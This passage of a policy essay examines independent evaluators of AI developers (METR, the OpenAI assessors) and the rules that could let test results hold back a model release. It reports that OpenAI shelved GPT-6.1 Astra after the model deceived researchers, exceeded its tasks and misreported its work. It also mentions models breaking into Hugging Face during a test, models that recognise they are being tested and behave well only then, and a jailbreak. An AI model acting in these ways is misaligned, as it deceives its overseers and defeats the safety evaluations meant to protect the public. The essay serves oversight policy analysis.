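METR will examine OpenAI's largest training run of one kind and set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, will instead produce findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some. Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, but OpenAI's interest in buying Goodfire makes it awkward for Goodfire to judge OpenAI.

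Critics say OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before discussing anything of substance, so someone with a serious worry about a manager's decision would probably keep quiet.

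OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like" and plans a broader assessment for early 2027. The pilots may well lead to better arrangements, but METR currently has considerably more freedom at Anthropic than any of the four assessors has at OpenAI.

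### The dispute over METR's independence

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, the newsletter writer SE Gyges answers with a flat no. The article appeared a month before Anthropic announced its terms, but most of its objections concern METR itself.

The most serious concern is about social ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable relationships would have to withdraw from an audit. At the New York Fed, the fear was that examiners would become friends with bankers after moving into their offices, whereas some METR staff had friends at AI companies before the evaluation began.

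Gyges also points to METR's size. METR has told the press that it employs about 35 people, only some of whom assess companies. Anthropic employs thousands.

The objections about money are less direct. METR takes no cash from AI companies for evaluations, but it accepts tokens, the units in which developers sell use of their models. Gyges values these at millions of dollars. Gyges also points to a connection through Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Coefficient funded the organisation METR spun out of, and later funded a RAND Corporation programme that gave METR $10 million. Gyges cannot prove that anyone intended the RAND money for METR, and concedes that METR has mostly cut the direct tie.

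The last objection is that Anthropic can end METR's access. This gives METR's staff a reason to stay on good terms with the company, whatever their publication rights.

METR has answered some of this itself. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has said that it prioritises independence and has not taken payment from frontier developers for running evaluations. According to its donation page, METR cannot accept gifts made by, or at the direction of, those companies' employees. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in funding commitments from the previous six months, so the $10 million from RAND is a modest share of its resources. METR also promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in its assessments.

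The donation rule covers employees but not outside investors, so it doesn't fully answer the complaint about Coefficient Giving. An evaluator has to run a model to test it, so free tokens for that purpose are no more suspicious than giving a bank examiner a desk in the bank. But Barnes acknowledges that several companies also provide free access for METR's other research, which looks more like a benefit that METR would be sorry to lose.

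METR's published criticisms of Anthropic are better evidence than its policies that it does not simply protect its friends. METR (2026) found in May that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, and the company planned changes in response. In November, METR said the next report made the acceleration sound smaller than the private evidence suggested.

But METR's account of its four-company pilot supports part of Gyges's case. METR says that its need for strong working relationships with companies made it slower to contest redactions. In some cases it also left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Accepting a redaction to preserve a relationship is more worrying than leaving out a weak claim, which is ordinary good practice, because readers can't tell what is missing. METR seems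 willing to contradict a company in public on the main question but more accommodating about the supporting evidence.

### What a contract can copy from bank examination

A contract can give a private evaluator much of what a bank examiner works with day to day, including a desk, records, interviews and a regular schedule. METR designed its four-company pilot to recur periodically, independent of product launches, much like the annual cycle of bank examinations. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, and Transluce's report to the board committee copies another banking practice.

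Without a new law, companies could also promise to answer each of an evaluator's findings in writing by a deadline, and to give the evaluator several months' notice before ending its access. They could deposit the unredacted report with an outside law firm, with instructions to release it to investigators after a serious accident.

Private evaluators have one advantage over government examiners, because a president cannot dismiss METR's leaders or order them to stop publishing reports. The White House stopped most of CAISI's publications, but METR continued to publish.

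A contract binds only the developers that sign it, and those most in need of inspection may be the least willing to sign. Even the companies that signed the White House Accord can choose their own evaluators. Bank examination is also backed by criminal law, whereas the usual remedies for breaking a contract are compensation or an order to perform it. To get either, METR would have to sue the company that controls its access.

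A legal exception lets banks share their lawyers' advice with supervisors and still keep it from people who sue them. Only a legislature could give AI developers the same exception, because no agreement between Anthropic and METR could bind a court hearing someone else's lawsuit.

Neither METR nor the other evaluators can order a developer to fix a problem. In June 2026 Amodei went beyond private agreements and called for mandatory government testing of risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

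A government could give private experts legal backing instead of replacing them. METR already works with Britain's AISI and gives technical assistance to the European AI Office. The European Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model whether or not its developer agrees. But it has to consider an expert's recent contracts with developers, so METR's work inside Anthropic could make the Commission less likely to appoint it to evaluate Anthropic's models.

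## What a test result should do to a release

METR can publish its doubts about Anthropic, and CAISI can warn OpenAI that an attacker could take over one of its products, but neither can stop a model's release. A law could give their findings more force. The options range from advice that a developer may ignore to a ban on releasing any model without government approval.

### Five rules, from weakest to strongest

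The time limits in this table are examples, but both sides should know each actual deadline in advance.

| Rule | Who decides | On what evidence | By when | Who can appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | The developer | The test result and anything else it considers relevant | No deadline | Nobody, since the result binds no one |
| Written answer | The developer, with a named executive signing the answer | The finding and the developer's plan for dealing with it | Two weeks after the finding | The tester, to the developer's board |
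| Timed hold | The tester starts the hold, and the developer decides once it expires | A result beyond a threshold set in advance | 30 days, or sooner if a retest clears the model | The developer, to a reviewer outside the test team |
| Objection | A government official | The finding, the retest and the developer's reply | Before the hold expires | The developer, to a court |
| Approval | A government official | The developer's proof that the model is safe enough | A fixed period, but the model stays off the market until the official agrees | The developer, to a court |

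Advice works when the repair is quick. OpenAI fixed the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent within a business day, though no law required it to. If the repair would delay the launch, advice fails because the developer can release the model anyway and the public may never hear about the warning.

A written answer creates a record, so an executive who has signed a statement that a risk is acceptable will find it hard to claim ignorance later. But a developer can write a good answer and change nothing. Silicon Valley Bank's board treated examiners' findings as a compliance exercise, and an AI developer could do the same and launch on the day it replied.

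If officials do nothing, a timed hold delays the model's release, while the two weaker rules let it go on sale. Congress tried something similar for banks with prompt corrective action, but Silicon Valley Bank never reached the trigger. A hold on AI models could fail in the same way if a developer trained its model to score just inside the threshold. Testers might also hesitate to flag a model if they knew that doing so would cost the company a month's sales. The hold is also useful only if someone uses the time for further tests.

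If those tests confirm the danger, someone needs the power to object to the release. The closest existing example is the European Commission's power to restrict or recall a model. An official with this power may hesitate too long, as the Federal Reserve did with Silicon Valley Bank, or may object for reasons that have little to do with the test. Appeals can also fail, because judges tend to defer to officials on secret technical evidence, and if a ruling takes a year, the developer may have already replaced the model.

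Requiring approval before release puts the burden of proof on the developer, as it does on a drug company with a new medicine. Executive Order 14409 states that it creates no such requirement. The main drawback of approval is that every model has to wait, including the safe ones, and officials can block a model without giving reasons, just by not answering. Officials may also become too cautious, because the public would blame them for a disaster but would hardly notice a useful product that arrived late. Or they might approve almost everything, since they would deal with the same few companies repeatedly.

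### An illustration with 100 models

The right rule depends partly on how often the test is wrong. The following numbers are an illustration, not an estimate from real tests. Suppose that 5 of 100 models are dangerous, and that a test catches 80 per cent of the dangerous models but wrongly flags 10 per cent of the others:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 4 | 1 | 5 |
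| Safe | 9.5 | 85.5 | 95 |
| Total | 13.5 | 86.5 | 100 |

Only 4 of the 13.5 flagged models, or roughly 30 per cent, are dangerous. Banning every flagged model would keep nine or ten safe models off the market to stop four dangerous ones. That might be worthwhile if the danger were a pandemic, but it would usually make more sense to hold the flagged models and test them more closely.

Suppose a second test is as accurate as the first and its mistakes are unrelated. On average it would again flag 3.2 of the four dangerous models and about one of the safe ones. About 77 per cent of the models flagged twice would then be dangerous, which is a much better basis for a government objection. But the second test would wrongly clear 0.8 dangerous models on average, in addition to the one that passed the first test. A slower, deeper test should miss fewer, though a model that can recognise when it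 is being tested might pass both.

The share of flags that are right also depends on how common dangerous models are. If only one model in 100 were dangerous, about 7 per cent of flags would be right, and the case against an immediate ban would be even stronger.

Now suppose examiners suppress half of all flags, correct or not. Two of the four warnings about dangerous models disappear, so three of the five dangerous models pass instead of one. Even a perfect test would catch only 2.5 of the five on average with half its flags suppressed, fewer than the four the imperfect test catches when nobody interferes. Protecting the examiners' findings can therefore matter more than improving the test.

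Suppression would also be hard to detect from outside. About 30 per cent of the published flags would still be correct, so someone who checked only those would see nothing unusual.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: a release that OpenAI stopped itself

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned to launch it in October. The Wall Street Journal reported that in internal tests the model didn't follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the tasks it had been given (cited in Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said it had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one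 testing whether a model stays within its authorised scope and the other whether it reports what it has done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*).

This is good evidence that a developer will sometimes give up a launch because of a bad test result, even when no law requires it. But the decision was easier because OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two smaller models the week before, so its customers already had something new. The faults were also bad for business, because few customers want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. A developer has less commercial reason to hold back a model that does exactly what its users ask, even when a user asks for help with a biological weapon.

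A state examiner would not have changed the outcome, but could have found out things that OpenAI had no duty to disclose. The examiner could have learned when the company set its standard for release, and whether GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, had met that standard by a wide margin. The examiner could also have checked whether OpenAI's own staff kept using the shelved model, since cancelling a release doesn't necessarily end internal use. With access to several developers, an examiner could have checked whether a competitor was about to launch a model with the same faults.

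The examiner would have been most useful if OpenAI later wanted to release a repaired version. Someone would then have to judge whether the model had become more honest or had only learned to behave well in tests, and OpenAI would have a financial interest in the answer.

### What the bills in Congress would do

Several American bills would require some kind of testing or audit, but most would give the result less force than their supporters or the press sometimes suggest.

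Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025. The bill would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have to take part and, on request, hand over the model's code, weights and training data. Violations would cost at least $1 million a day.

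The bill covered in Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) bans a release only if the developer has failed to take part or has withheld material. The article described the bill as banning a model until it meets required safety criteria, but the bill's text contains no such criteria. Access would be compulsory, but the department's report to the developer on the risks would be advisory, and the developer could release the model whatever the report said.

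The bill also doesn't say how long a test may take or whether a developer must wait for the report before releasing a model. The department could argue that a developer has not "participated" until the test is over, so a slow test could delay release indefinitely. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), an essay from a research institute that warns of existential risks from AI, nevertheless welcomes the bill as a foundation for later governance. The bill is partly meant to gather evidence. Within 360 days the energy secretary would have to recommend a permanent system to Congress, including licensing requirements, and the testing programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

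The mandatory-review bill that a Republican senator blocked exactly a year later, on 29 September 2026, was a different bill, sponsored by Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat. *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reports that he promised to keep pushing for it. A single objection can stop a bill when its sponsor asks the Senate to pass it without a vote.

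Warner had already proposed compulsory access in July, in the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*. A developer would have to give the NSA's AI security centre access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before putting it on the market. A developer that didn't would have a week to withdraw the model and hand it over, and would then face a fine of at least $100,000 a day. But the NSA would respond only with "voluntary security guidance", which a developer that had shared its model on time could ignore without penalty.

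In the House, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, began in June 2026 with a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It would establish CAISI by law, but CAISI's standards would be voluntary. Licensed private verifiers would audit large developers twice a year, and IAPP's *A view from DC* describes an accompanying liability shield. The draft's table of contents lists no section on stopping a release.

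Obernolte and Trahan added that power in July, after the export controls on Anthropic's models. Their *FRONTIER Act* (2026) combines a written answer with a power to object. It grew out of the draft, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

The written answer would apply to the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each would have to hire a licensed verifier to assess how it manages catastrophic risks. The verifier would report at least every six months to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time, so the developer couldn't see the final report first and press for changes. The developer would have 14 days to tell the verifier how it would correct any problems, and the verifier would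 then have a week to say whether the plan was adequate. Within 30 days of the original report, the department would receive a summary of the findings and the verifier's opinion.

This is stronger than anything in CAISI's published arrangements, but the verifier would assess the company's practices every six months, not every model before launch. The developer would also choose its own verifier. The department could revoke the licence of a verifier that lost its independence or approved inadequate protections. This would give verifiers a reason to be careful, but the department might act only after something had gone wrong.

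The power to object belongs to the commerce secretary, who could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Broadly, that means a present or impending risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The process would work like this:

1. The secretary issues a provisional order, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. The order lasts up to 45 days.
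2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing. The secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide, and must show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The secretary can issue a final order for 90 days, with written reasons, and renew it after making a new finding.
4. The developer can challenge the final order in the federal district court in Washington, D.C.

Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully could lead to ten years in prison. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the secretary within 72 hours. But the bill sets no deadline for the secretary to act, so the warning could be left waiting, as Silicon Valley Bank's draft memorandum was.

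King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, prefers this approach over writing technical standards into law because verifiers can change their methods as models change. ArcaMax reported that NetChoice, a technology trade group, had objected to the earlier draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and said it could put trade secrets at risk. The FRONTIER Act would also prevent states from imposing their own duties on developers in areas such as risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, which would displace much of New York's RAISE Act.

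Senators from both parties were drafting another bill that autumn, which would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Their talks had stalled by 29 September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The FRONTIER Act was still pending in a House committee (LegiScan, *US HB9925*). Any of these bills not passed before the current Congress ends in January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

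### Partner releases and internal use

A rule that applies only to public releases can miss a model that many people already use. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that on 26 June 2026 the Commerce Department let roughly 100 vetted American companies, along with federal agencies and national laboratories, use Anthropic's Mythos 5 again. A hundred companies can have hundreds of thousands of employees, and any employee with access could misuse the model or lose a password. A developer could also keep a model at this stage for months without releasing it to the public.

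The bills differ in what they would catch:

| Bill | Release to a few partners | Use inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley and Blumenthal | Covered, because the partners are outside the developer's custody | The release ban doesn't apply, but the duty to take part in testing covers developers that have begun to set up a training run |
| Warner, July 2026 | Probably covered if the developer supplies the model commercially | Not covered |
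| FRONTIER Act | Covered, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model | Covered by the verifiers' assessments and the secretary's orders |

The exception in the FRONTIER Act is reasonable, since a developer shouldn't have to treat its outside testers as customers. But a company could call its first paying customers "evaluators". Limiting the number of evaluators, or banning companies from charging them, would make that harder.

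Internal use needs a different remedy. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during a test, before any release decision. A regulator can't sensibly forbid a developer from running a model that it is trying to test and repair. It could instead restrict what the model can reach, for example by keeping it off the internet until the developer has fixed the fault. The FRONTIER Act would allow such partial restrictions. For a hold to work, it would have to begin when the model first gets such access inside the company or when the first outside partner receives the model, whichever comes sooner.

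### Objections to a government veto

While a model is on hold, its developer earns nothing from it and users can't benefit from it. Lau and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 critical flaws in open-source software in a single month. Delaying a model like that gives attackers more time to find the same flaws. This is a strong argument against making every model wait for approval, but a weaker one against a hold that applies only after a bad result. In the illustration above, a hold would delay nine or ten safe models, while an approval rule would delay all 95. Officials could also let maintainers of important software use a model under supervision during the hold.

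**Competition with China.** In September 2026 the House speaker, Mike Johnson, said Congress should "not smother American innovation", and the next day President Trump wrote that China's president had promised to put nothing in AI's way (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026). Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) reports that the White House gave a similar warning when Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill.

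Holding one release for a few weeks would not stop a company from training its next model, so it should have little effect on the technological race. The commercial effect could be larger, because customers can download a strong Chinese model while they wait. A law could apply the same rule to Chinese companies that sell in the United States, but not to open models that people have already downloaded. But releasing a dangerous American model also gives it to China's hackers. The objection is therefore a better argument for short deadlines than for having no veto.

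A developer could object on free speech grounds, arguing that a model is expression and that requiring permission to publish it is a prior restraint, which American courts rarely allow. In 1999 a federal appeals panel struck down licensing rules for publishing encryption code, partly because they gave officials too much discretion and no firm deadline. The full court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, so it is not binding precedent, but it shows what judges might look for in a licensing rule.

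The government's best reply is that it would be regulating what a product can do, such as attacking a power grid, and not the opinions it expresses. A law would be easier to defend if it named specific harms and gave developers quick access to a judge. The FRONTIER Act is fairly specific about harms, and it excludes risks from information that is already publicly accessible in a similar form. It is weaker on access to a judge, because a developer could challenge the law itself at once but could not ask a court to review a provisional order until the secretary had issued a final one.

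The events of June 2026 show why developers fear political misuse. According to Lau and colleagues, officials asked Anthropic to withdraw its models over what Amodei called a "narrow potential jailbreak", meaning a limited way around their safeguards, and he refused. The administration then imposed export controls. Officials at first demanded that Anthropic guarantee nobody could get around the safeguards on any of its frontier models, which security experts said might be impossible. Dean Ball, the main author of Trump's AI Action Plan, who was about to join OpenAI, said the government's requirements "change constantly and are always a secret".

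But the administration did all this without a law giving it a veto, so rejecting such a law would not remove the danger. Anthropic itself accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process "grounded in technical facts". The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency orders the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A company could ask a court to stop any other attempt.

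That protection covers only actions based substantially on such a risk, so an official who wanted to punish a company could avoid it by giving a different reason, such as foreign policy. The commerce secretary, a political appointee, would choose the hearing officer and could overrule the department's own AI security chief.

A politician could misuse the power just as easily by protecting a favoured company. No court would review that decision, because there would be no order for anyone to appeal. An automatic hold offers some protection, since a bad test result would trigger it without a political appointee's permission. An official who wanted to help the company would have to lift the hold in writing, and an inspector general could later ask why.
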